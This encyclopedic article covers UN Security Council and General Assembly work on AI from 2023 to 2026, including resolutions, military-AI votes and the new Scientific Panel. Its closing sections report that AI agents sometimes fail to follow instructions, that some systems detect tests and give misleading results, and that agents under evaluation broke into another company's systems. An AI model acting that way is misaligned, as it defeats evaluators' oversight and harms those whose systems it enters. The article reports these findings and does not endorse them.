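# UN General Assembly and Security Council action on artificial intelligence

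## What the two UN bodies can do, and the Security Council's first AI debate in 2023

The General Assembly and the Security Council are the two main political bodies of the United Nations. All 193 member states sit in the Assembly, and fifteen of them sit in the Council, which is responsible for peace and security. The Council held its first formal meeting devoted to artificial intelligence (AI) on 18 July 2023. Since then, the Council has discussed AI again several times, and the Assembly has adopted resolutions on it, created a panel of scientists and started a yearly meeting of governments. The weight of each action depends on which body took it and in what form.

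### The General Assembly

Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, the Assembly may discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations to member states or to the Council. Article 11 extends this to the principles of disarmament. The one restriction, in Article 12, is that the Assembly may not make recommendations on a particular dispute or situation while the Council is dealing with it, unless the Council asks. AI in general is hardly a dispute or situation in that sense, so both bodies can work on it at once.

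States can ignore an Assembly recommendation, but the Assembly has firmer powers over the UN itself. It approves the budget (Article 17) and can create subsidiary bodies (Article 22), such as an expert panel, without a new treaty.

One member state, the main sponsor, drafts a resolution, looks for co-sponsors and negotiates the wording with other delegations. The Assembly divides much of its agenda among the United Nations' *Six Main Committees*. Every member state has a seat on each committee. The First Committee handles disarmament and the Second handles economics. The committee that receives the draft acts on it and then reports to the plenary, the full Assembly, which makes the final decision. Under Rule 65 of the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure*, the plenary must wait for that report unless it decides otherwise. A sponsor can also take a draft straight to the plenary. It then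 normally finishes negotiating before submitting the text, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide for people who run student simulations of the UN.

The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* estimates that the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus. Consensus means only that no state asked for a vote, so a government may dislike several paragraphs, let the text through, and explain its reservations afterwards. Any delegation can ask for a recorded vote, and the UN then publishes how each state voted. Most questions need a simple majority, and recommendations on keeping international peace and security need two thirds, not counting abstentions.

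The preference for consensus gives every delegation some bargaining power, since sponsors will soften a text to keep a reluctant state from calling a vote. But if a state holds out too long, the sponsors may go to a vote, win it, and withdraw the concessions they had offered. An AI resolution that passes by consensus may therefore have been softened to secure agreement, and the published result doesn't show what each state wanted.

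### The Security Council

The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten that the Assembly elects for two-year terms. Under Article 25 of the Charter, all UN members agree to carry out its decisions. If the Council finds a threat to the peace under Article 39, it can order measures such as cutting trade or communications (Article 41) and, if those are inadequate, use force (Article 42). Article 26 also makes it responsible for drawing up plans to regulate armaments. The Council has made little use of that power since 1952, when it dissolved the commission it had set up to do this, according to *The UN Security Council Handbook* (2019) by Security Council Report, a New York organisation that follows the Council's work.

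A Security Council decision on a substantive matter needs nine votes in favour and none against from a permanent member. A permanent member can veto a decision by voting against it, but not by abstaining. Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but permanent members cannot veto them.

A Council meeting need not lead to a decision at all. From weakest to strongest, the main possibilities are these:

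| Product | Who must agree | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome | Nobody | A public formal meeting still leaves a verbatim record |
| Remarks to the press | All members approve the points beforehand | The president reads them aloud; there is no document |
| Press statement | All 15 members | A published text, but not a Council decision |
| Presidential statement | All 15 members | A formal decision |
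| Resolution | Nine members, with no veto | A formal decision, and the usual vehicle for binding orders |

The president also issues notes and letters, mostly about working methods and appointments. The instruments in the bottom two rows are closer in law than diplomats tend to assume. Sievers and Daws (2016), in *Presidential statements adopted in 2015 which contain mandatory language*, argue that the legal force of a Council decision depends on its content, not its format, and they list presidential statements in which the Council "demands" that armed groups stop fighting. They concede that members put most mandatory provisions into resolutions because of a widespread belief that resolutions carry more authority. A presidential statement can also be harder to get, because any of the fifteen members can block one, whereas an elected member acting alone cannot block a resolution.

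The Council's presidency rotates monthly among its members in English alphabetical order. The president cannot deliver any of these products alone, but can put a favoured subject on the month's programme after consulting the other members. If someone objects to a meeting's agenda, the Council settles it by a procedural vote, so a permanent member cannot veto a discussion. The president's event may be an open debate, in which states outside the Council can ask to speak, or a briefing, in which invited speakers address the members and the members respond. Any member can also host an Arria-formula meeting, an informal gathering that does not need the whole Council's agreement.

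### The meeting of 18 July 2023

The United Kingdom held the Security Council presidency in July 2023 and made a meeting on AI one of its main events. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced in June that Britain would host a summit on AI safety later in the year, and Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview published the day before the meeting, treated the two events as parts of one campaign. The Council had touched on AI before, in sessions on cybersecurity and peacekeeping technology and in an Arria-formula meeting on emerging technologies that China organised in 2021 with Kenya and Mexico. For the July meeting, Security Council Report's *July 2023 Monthly Forecast* (2023) stated that "No outcome is anticipated," meaning that the Council was not expected to produce a text.

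The same forecast listed Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the investor Kai-Fu Lee as the likely outside speakers, but the British invited Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. James Cleverly, the British foreign secretary, chaired the meeting. Its format was a briefing, though people commonly call it a debate, and only three briefers and the fifteen Council members spoke. The verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023) runs to 23 pages and covers a little over two hours.

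António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, spoke first and gave three reasons why AI would be hard to govern: powerful models were already available to the public, the tools could be moved around the world almost without trace, and private companies led the field to a degree seen in few other strategic technologies. He welcomed calls from some states for a new UN entity and named three existing bodies as possible models. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses research and has no power over anyone. Guterres did not choose between them, but he wanted the new body to "establish and administer" agreed mechanisms of monitoring and governance, which goes well beyond assessing research. As a first step, he was convening an advisory board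 to report on the options by the end of the year.

His other proposals mostly concerned weapons and security, and he was about to publish them in a policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*. He wanted each state to adopt a national strategy on responsible AI, and all states to negotiate norms for its military use and a framework for overseeing its use in counter-terrorism. He also wanted governments to conclude, by 2026, a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets by themselves. The treaty would ban only those that both work without human control or oversight and cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war. He also urged states to agree that humans must never give up control of nuclear weapons.

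Clark mainly argued that governments should not leave the development of AI to companies, including his own. He asked the Council to think of AI as a kind of labour that a handful of firms produce and anyone can buy and sell at the speed of a computer. He warned of misuse (a system that helps with biology may also help someone make a biological weapon) and of unpredictability, since developers do not understand their own systems well. He proposed testing as the remedy. No standards existed at that time for testing the most advanced systems for misuse, discrimination or safety, so companies knew far more than the governments meant to regulate them.

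Zeng argued that current AI systems only seem intelligent, so no one should let them make life-and-death decisions or conduct negotiations between countries. He said humans must have real control of weapons, which meant, for example, not overloading the operator with information. He also told the Council that both near-term and long-term AI carry a risk of human extinction. His one institutional suggestion was a Council working group on AI, where experts could reach agreement more easily than ambassadors. The Council could create one under Article 29 of the Charter, but no member took up the idea in the meeting.

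### Positions, and the doubt about the forum

Cleverly set out four British principles: AI should be open, responsible, secure and resilient. He wanted governments to shape global rules urgently, but pointed to work already under way in other bodies and to the coming British summit. He did not comment on Guterres's new entity, and neither did Jeffrey DeLaurentis, who spoke for the United States. DeLaurentis described voluntary American guidelines for managing AI risks and asked all states to endorse a US declaration on the responsible military use of AI, under which a human chain of command would remain accountable. He added that no state should use AI to censor or repress people.

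Zhang Jun, China's ambassador, called for ethical rules that would keep the technology "from running away from us like a wild horse", in the official English translation. He wanted humans to keep the ability to pause AI, and each country to be free to govern it according to its own conditions. He backed a central coordinating role for the UN and accused "certain developed countries" of building exclusive clubs and obstructing other countries' technological progress. He did not dispute Britain's choice of the Security Council as a forum, and said the Council could study how AI affects conflicts.

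Russia objected. Dmitry Polyanskiy called the choice of the Council "not obvious", arguing that the unknowns about AI still outnumbered the knowns and that the British had shown no concrete link to peace and security. He thought the subject belonged in the specialist groups already discussing autonomous weapons and the security of information technology, and that duplicating their work would do harm. He also opposed any supranational body to oversee AI, which put Russia against the most ambitious version of Guterres's plan. Polyanskiy read out an answer from an AI system and said it agreed with him, although the answer began with the statement that AI can pose certain threats to international peace and security, and went on to list cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and disinformation.

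Brazil and Ghana made a better case than Russia for caution about the Council's role, and did so without Russia's hostility. Brazil's ambassador, who opened with a paragraph written by ChatGPT, argued that AI was mostly a civilian technology and that its largest effects would come from peaceful uses. The ambassador said that handling AI mainly in the Council would "overly securitize" it, and that the Assembly, where every state has a seat, was the better place for a long discussion. Ghana also argued that the Council should not be the only body writing principles for AI.

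The British had tried to answer this in advance. Woodward (2023), in *Letter dated 14 July 2023 from the Permanent Representative*, claimed only that the Council had a role in considering "how new technologies intersect with its mandate", and listed ways AI already did so, from monitoring ceasefires to disinformation aimed at peacekeepers. In the debate, Cleverly added deterrence and strategic stability. DeLaurentis argued that the Council had dealt with dual-use technologies before. He gave no example, but the Council's committee on weapons of mass destruction is an obvious one. Malta and Albania also saw a role for the Council in watching for threats. Switzerland proposed something like a division of labour, in which the Council would monitor the dangers and the Assembly would guide it on the legal framework.

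That reply is more convincing for particular threats than for AI as a whole, and few of the Council's defenders claimed otherwise. Brazil wanted the Council to stay vigilant and ready to respond to incidents. Apart from Russia, the members disagreed more about how much of the subject the Council should take on than about whether it should discuss AI at all.

Members differed more on autonomous weapons. Ecuador wanted a ban wherever sufficient human control was impossible, and Malta also wanted a ban, while France and Japan preferred to continue the existing expert talks. No member repeated the 2026 deadline.

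### What followed

The members adopted nothing, not even a press statement, but the verbatim record shows where fifteen governments stood. The UN's own press summary, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, differs from that record on Mozambique's position. The summary describes Mozambique as citing "credible evidence" of a real risk and therefore calling for an international agreement, but in the record Mozambique called for a treaty only if credible evidence emerged that AI poses an existential risk.

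Guterres got some of what he had asked for. He set up his advisory body later in 2023. In August 2025, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025), the Assembly settled the terms of a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel reports once a year and is much closer to the climate panel than to the atomic energy agency. In December 2024, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI, affirming that international law applies and asking Guterres to gather states' views. This was a start on the norms he wanted, but it did not establish them. The weapons treaty made the least progress. In September 2025, with no treaty agreed and a year left before the deadline, he returned to the Council and warned against "killer robots", as UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2025) reported.

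## The General Assembly's AI resolutions of 2024

In the Security Council's 2023 debate, Brazil argued that the General Assembly was the better place for a long discussion of AI. The Assembly adopted its first general resolutions on AI in 2024. The United States led one in March, and China led another in July. Both passed by consensus, and neither covers military uses. The Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI by recorded vote in December.

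### The American resolution

UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development* (2024), first appeared as a draft on 11 March with 55 sponsors, including much of Europe, Brazil, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. China was not among them but signed on before the Assembly acted. By 21 March more than 120 other states backed the text, according to the UN economic and social department's notice *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

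The United States took the draft to the plenary without going through the Main Committees, so most of the bargaining was probably over by 11 March. States adopted that draft without a vote, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, hoped the negotiations would serve as a model for talks on military AI. She also wanted the text to complement the Global Digital Compact, a wider agreement on digital policy that states were still negotiating.

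Much of the resolution concerns development. The Assembly resolves to close the gaps in access to AI between and within countries, and calls on governments to help poorer ones with training, money, connectivity and technology. The safety content is mostly in paragraph 6, which lists seventeen kinds of measure. A government that followed it would test systems for risks before release, let users and outsiders report flaws and incidents, and promote labels for AI-generated content where feasible. It would also protect personal data and offer some form of redress to people harmed by automated decisions. But the Assembly only "encourages" these measures, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities, so a government can skip any item and still say it is acting on the resolution.

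The Assembly asks little of companies. It encourages them to obey applicable laws and to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a voluntary standard from 2011. It also asks UN agencies to keep assessing and improving their response to AI within their existing resources.

The firmest language is in paragraph 5, where the Assembly calls on all member states, and others where applicable, to "refrain from or cease the use of" two kinds of AI system. The first is impossible to operate without breaking international human rights law. The second poses "undue risks" to people's human rights, above all the rights of those in vulnerable situations.

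In UN drafting, "calls upon" is firmer than "encourages" and softer than "demands", but it is still a recommendation, like everything else in the text. The recommendation is drastic, because states should stop using the system altogether, and the paragraph does not add "where appropriate". Its weakness lies more in the tests than in the verb. A police force could use face recognition to find a missing child or to follow dissidents, so the technology is not *impossible* to operate lawfully, and the first test does not cover it. The "undue risks" test would cover more, but the Assembly named nobody to decide when a risk is undue. Where a state's treaty obligations already forbid a system, the paragraph adds no new legal duty.

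### The Chinese resolution

On 1 July 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted China's text, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, as resolution 78/311 without first sending it to a Main Committee. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that it had over 140 sponsors. China Daily's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024), a state-media report that calls the result historic, says Chinese diplomats held four rounds of consultations with member states.

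Capacity-building here means giving a country the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI and develop its own. The Assembly encourages governments to include this in their national development plans and invest in it. It encourages developed countries, and developing countries able to do so, to share knowledge, train people, hold workshops, and set up training centres and voluntary joint laboratories. It also calls on international financial institutions to strengthen this work in developing countries. Companies appear mainly as one of many partners, along with universities and civil society, in spreading the benefits of AI.

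The resolution gives the UN more specific work than the March resolution did. UN agencies are to provide tailored assistance, and the Secretary-General is to report on the particular difficulties of developing countries at the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025. He must do this "within existing resources", which means without new money. South Centre (2024), a research organisation set up by developing countries, listed ethical and equitable AI among the resolution's aims, along with capacity-building. The operative paragraphs mention bias, human rights and linguistic diversity, but most of the practical proposals concern training, finance and access.

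### The two texts compared

| Point | 78/265 (led by the United States) | 78/311 (led by China) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and trustworthiness | Seventeen measures, including testing before release and incident reporting | The same general definition, but few safety measures beyond action against bias |
| Human rights | A call to stop using systems that cannot comply | A statement that all must respect human rights, with no call to stop using anything |
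| Capacity-building | A major theme, with seven kinds of help for developing countries | The main subject, with training courses, centres and laboratories |
| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Business environment | Recognises a need for collaboration to make it fair and non-discriminatory | Calls on the international community to make it so |
| Role of the UN | "Uniquely contributes" to global consensus on AI | "Central and coordinating role" in international development cooperation |
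| Military AI | Outside the definition of the systems it covers | Expressly outside its scope |
| Follow-up | No new report | One report from the Secretary-General |

Technology transfer to developing countries "on mutually agreed terms" requires the owner's consent, so neither resolution obliges a company to give anyone its models or chips. Both also mention respect for intellectual property rights.

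The business clause matters more to the rivalry between China and the United States. It calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". Almost the same phrase was already in the American text, within a long paragraph on competition and cooperation, but China gave it its own paragraph and a firmer verb. Diplomats could easily read the clause as a Chinese complaint about American restrictions on technology. On the day of adoption, Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, strongly criticised a rule that the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI and other technologies, ABC News reported. He could use the phrase as agreed UN language for that complaint, although it did not oblige the United States to change the rule.

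China settled for a smaller UN role in resolution 78/311 than it had asked for in the Security Council a year before, when Zhang Jun, Fu's predecessor, wanted the organisation at the centre of AI governance. The resolution keeps the words "central and coordinating role" but applies them only to development cooperation. The American resolution makes a broader statement about the UN's role in AI, crediting the organisation with a unique contribution to global consensus, but gives it no authority over national rules.

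The military exclusions also differ slightly. China's text states that it "does not touch" military development or use. The American text puts the exclusion in its definition of "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but paragraph 5, which calls on states to stop using certain systems, does not use that phrase. A lawyer might therefore argue that the call also applies to armed forces, though the rest of the text makes it unlikely that the sponsors meant this.

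### Why each power supported the other

Fu told reporters that the two resolutions were complementary, with the American one "more general" and his own about capacity-building. He also thanked the United States for its "positive role". Both sides had more practical reasons for their support, which are evident in the wording of the resolutions.

China could accept 78/265 because it puts development first and recognises "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches". Zhang had asked in the Council that each country be free to govern AI according to its own conditions. The human rights paragraph was presumably less welcome, but it did not subject Chinese systems to inspection. By supporting the resolution, China also helped establish that the Assembly could deal with AI by consensus, which was useful when China's own draft came up three months later.

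The Chinese draft posed little risk to the United States. It reaffirms resolution 78/265, repeats that resolution's definition of trustworthy AI and requires respect for human rights. The new cooperation frameworks it proposes are voluntary. Opposing the draft would have meant opposing help for poorer countries over language the United States had mostly accepted already.

The United States and China each gained from being first in its own field. The United States supplied the vocabulary for general AI policy at the UN and got China to accept a call to abandon some uses of AI on human rights grounds. China became the sponsor of the resolution that developing countries could cite when asking for training and equipment, which attracted more co-sponsors than the American one. Neither country had to give up a domestic policy, which made agreement easier and is a reason not to read too much into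 the consensus.

### What followed from the two texts

China and Zambia later hosted a meeting on AI capacity-building for other member states. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* links the event to resolution 78/311. The meeting's stated aims were to help governments understand AI development and to share the benefits more evenly. It lasted an hour and three quarters.

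Larger effects are hard to attribute to the resolutions. Neither included funding or a request that governments report on the measures they had taken. A country that adopts an AI law or opens a training centre may be acting on the Assembly's advice, or may have planned to do so anyway. The problem is worse for 78/265 because many of its seventeen measures were already familiar from national policy debates.

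Critics can fairly object that a resolution without monitoring, money or penalties leaves a government free to co-sponsor it and change nothing. Supporters usually reply that agreed language gives later negotiators a starting point, and the record partly supports this. The American text listed eleven stages in the life of an AI system, from "pre-design" to "decommissioning". China's text and the military resolution of December 2024 both repeat the list word for word, and both use the words "safe, secure and trustworthy".

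But those later texts repeated more of the definitions than the commitments, and neither includes the call to refrain from or cease using certain systems. The consensus did not last either. In November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* reported. The United States and the European Union both objected to the draft.

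### The resolutions on military AI

Before 2024, governments discussed military AI mostly in smaller groups outside the UN, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The Netherlands and South Korea brought the subject to the General Assembly's First Committee in October 2024. The initial draft, the General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), had 22 sponsors, including the United States, Britain, France, Brazil and Kenya.

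The Assembly adopted it as resolution 79/239 on 24 December. Unlike the two earlier resolutions, which excluded military AI, this one excludes civilian AI. In it, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the laws of war and human rights law, applies at every stage of a military AI system's life. The preamble lists an arms race, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict among the risks, and better protection of civilians among the possible benefits. It also mentions the need for safeguards on human judgment and control over the use of force, but no operative paragraph requires them.

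The Assembly mainly asks for more discussion. It encourages states to assess the implications, hold exchanges and share good practice with developing countries. It also asks the Secretary-General for a report that collects the views of governments, the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and catalogues proposed norms. António Guterres delivered the report in June 2025. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a survey of the year's diplomacy by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, it was the first report on military AI by a Secretary-General.

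In resolution 79/239, the Assembly told the Secretary-General to concentrate on uses of AI other than lethal autonomous weapons, which have their own series of resolutions. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) reported that the second in that series, resolution 79/62, created a new UN forum for discussing these weapons. In December 2025 the Assembly voted on new versions of 79/239 and 79/62, and on a first resolution about AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The 2025 figures below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, and the vote on 79/239 comes from the UN General Assembly record.

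| Plenary vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (79/62), 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| Military AI (79/239), 24 December 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military AI (80/58), 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in nuclear command, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The military AI text gained eight votes in its second year, but only because more states took part. Its share of the votes cast, counting abstentions, fell from about 96% to 94%. More importantly, the United States, which had sponsored and supported the 2024 version, voted against it in 2025, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States explained its vote by saying the process could lead to a global governance regime, a worry it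 also voiced in the Security Council.

The resolution set up only a three-day informal exchange in Geneva, after which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) would write what it describes as a factual summary. According to a United Nations transcript, the Dutch delegation acknowledged when it introduced the draft that some states wanted to move quickly while others were still working out national approaches. The sponsors did not presume a particular outcome. A future treaty was possible, but the resolution did not start negotiations on one.

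Support fell sharply when the Assembly moved from exchanging views to making a demand of nuclear states. In the nuclear resolution, it "demanded" that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Four of the Security Council's five permanent members, all nuclear powers, voted against it. They were the United States, Russia, Britain and France, the last two of which were also sponsors of the 2024 military text. A vote against the resolution is not necessarily a vote for machine control, since a government may object to other wording or to the forum.

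Non-governmental organisations attended the Geneva exchange on 15–17 June 2026. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes it as the first meeting of its kind under UN auspices. On 30 October the First Committee approved a third Dutch–Korean text, this time with a provision for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that 171 states supported it. That is four more than in the 2025 plenary, but the figures are not strictly comparable because attendance can change between a committee vote and the plenary.

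## The scientific panel and the global dialogue, 2024 to 2026

The Assembly's 2024 resolutions gave governments advice but created no standing body for AI. António Guterres had promised the Security Council an advisory body in July 2023, and its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue within the UN. The report found that 118 states were party to none of seven major AI governance initiatives. *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part* (Mishra and Manger, 2025) likewise says that the G7, the OECD and similar groups have largely left out more than 100 countries.

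The figure of 118 is based only on membership. A state outside all seven initiatives may have AI laws, and a group such as the G7 was never open to all states. Still, the figure gave the advisory body a simple argument for using the UN, that a minority of governments was writing rules that would affect the rest.

The Assembly took up both ideas within days. On 22 September 2024 it adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on international cooperation, with the Global Digital Compact as an annex. In the Compact, member states decided to establish an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) and to start a Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), but left the details to a later resolution.

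### Negotiating the terms

In November 2024 the Assembly's president asked the ambassadors of Spain and Costa Rica, Héctor Gómez and Maritza Chan, to lead the negotiations, according to Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). They produced a first draft in March 2025 and revised it four times by mid-July, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) from CADE, a civil society project on digital policy.

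The drafters had trouble with the question of who would choose the scientists. The first revision, as CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes it, gave the choice to a committee of twenty, half of them elected from states' nominees and half appointed by the Secretary-General. By June the committee had gone, and the Secretary-General was to propose a list for the Assembly to appoint. Other terms changed up to the end:

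| Point | Second revision, 4 June | Third revision, 24 June | Fourth revision, 17 July | Final text, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Only the Compact described as non-military | Outside the resolution | Also outside the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue | As in July |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
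| Most members allowed from one source | No limit | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Nominations by states | Due consideration | Due consideration | Not mentioned | Due consideration |
| What follows the Dialogues | A chapter in the Compact's review | An Assembly resolution on AI governance | A negotiated declaration | "Common understandings" from consultations |

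Successive revisions tightened the exclusion of military AI in two steps. In the second revision of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, the words "non-military domain" described only the Compact, and no sentence stopped the Panel from studying weapons. The third revision stated that the resolution itself "does not touch" military development or use, which Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) called an explicit clarification. It was still possible to argue that a panel created by a civilian resolution could take some of its evidence from warfare. The fourth revision applied the exclusion to "the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue" as well, and the final text kept this wording.

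The preamble limits the Panel to non-military uses of AI, but the Assembly named nobody to enforce the limit. It is also hard to apply to a technology with both civilian and military uses. The Panel can write, and has written, about criminals who use AI to break into computers, but assessing an army's use of the same methods would fall outside its mandate.

States also disagreed about what the Dialogue should lead to. CADE reports that the plan for a later Assembly resolution on AI governance was contentious. It was replaced with a declaration, which governments would still have had to negotiate. In the final version, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will only consult governments to identify "common understandings". A government that dislikes these can ignore them more easily than a text it has voted on.

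The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the UN's official summary of the meeting, Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (the main bloc of developing countries), said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not given up its priorities, above all capacity-building. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the Panel's scientific independence, while the United States did not block the resolution's adoption.

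### The Panel's mandate

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 provides for a scientific panel of 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General must publish selection criteria, hold an open call for candidates and recommend a list of members for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria include expertise in AI or a related field, geographical and gender balance, and a spread of countries at different levels of technological development. UN employees cannot serve on the panel.

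Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must continue to disclose them after appointment. The Assembly did not specify which interests would disqualify someone, who would decide, or whether the public could see the disclosures. A member with a large stake in an AI company would therefore comply with the requirement by declaring it.

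The members elect up to three vice-chairs and two co-chairs, of whom one must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The members must give the Assembly one summary report a year, which they present at the Dialogue, and may add thematic briefs when they think them necessary. The co-chairs also update the Assembly and hear governments' views up to twice a year.

The Panel's job is to synthesise and analyse existing research. The Assembly gave it no right to test companies' models or demand their data, so it depends on what others publish or choose to share. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It could report, for example, that a type of test finds dangerous faults before models are released, but should not tell governments to make that test compulsory.

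### The Dialogue's mandate

The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year. It alternates between Geneva and New York and is held alongside an existing UN event to save money. A meeting in New York launched the Dialogue in September 2025. The Assembly scheduled the first full Dialogue for Geneva in 2026, next to the AI for Good summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. The second is due in New York in 2027, next to the UN's forum on science and technology for development.

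Each Dialogue has a segment for senior government figures, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. The Assembly listed seven subjects for discussion, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight, the compatibility of national rules, and open-source software and models. The president of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs, again one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They write their own summary, which needs no government's approval.

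The common understandings are meant to inform a high-level review of the Compact during the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. At that review, states may also decide whether the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue should continue. The Panel's first members serve until February 2029, so governments could change or end its mandate while those members are still in office.

### The vote on the members

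The consensus lasted less than six months. When Guterres's list of 40 names reached the Assembly on 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. About 70 states did not vote.

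The United States objected to more than the choice of members. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and urged the organisation to return to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The Associated Press quoted the American diplomat Lauren Lovelace as refusing to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. Lovelace also complained that the selection had not been transparent. Guterres replied that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, which describes the process but not the reasons for choosing these 40.

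The charge of ceding authority is weak when applied to the panel, which is not allowed to recommend policy. It is stronger when applied to what the two bodies might become, especially since earlier drafts had provided for a resolution or declaration on AI governance. American allies in Europe and Asia nevertheless voted in favour, as did China and Russia.

Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia. Its representative alleged that he had close links to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank, and a possible conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on all 40 names as a single list, so a state could not reject one without withholding support from the rest. Britain, which voted in favour, asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

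The members come from 37 countries. The United States, China and Germany have two each, the most that the resolution allows. The members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### The Preliminary Report

The Panel first met in March 2026 and wrote its first report in about three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Bengio and Ressa presented the report with Guterres on 1 July. The *Preliminary Report* is intended as a foundation for the Panel's first comprehensive report, planned for 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The members broadly agreed with the findings, but none had to endorse every point.

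The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that AI's abilities were advancing faster than anyone could measure or govern them. It cited a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents (systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) would follow instructions, and noted growing evidence that they sometimes had not. Some systems could also recognise when someone was testing them and produce misleading results, which made the tests less reliable.

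The members gave as much attention to who controls the technology. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China had 15%. Most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models. More than a billion people used conversational AI every week, but use in the global South lagged far behind. The Panel argued that access alone would not close the gap, because a country also needs data, skills and working institutions to benefit.

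The Panel described the resulting problem for governments as an "evidence dilemma". If they wait for firm evidence of a harm, they may be too late to prevent it, but if they act sooner, they must rely on weak evidence. The Panel did not recommend either course. Its closest approach to advice was a statement that closing the gaps would require sustained investment in states' own capacity, which almost any government can accept in principle.

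### The brief on AI agents

The Panel's first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026 as leaders arrived in New York for the Assembly's annual debate, was more pointed. It dealt with an incident that July in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the debate's 194 speeches, compared with five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

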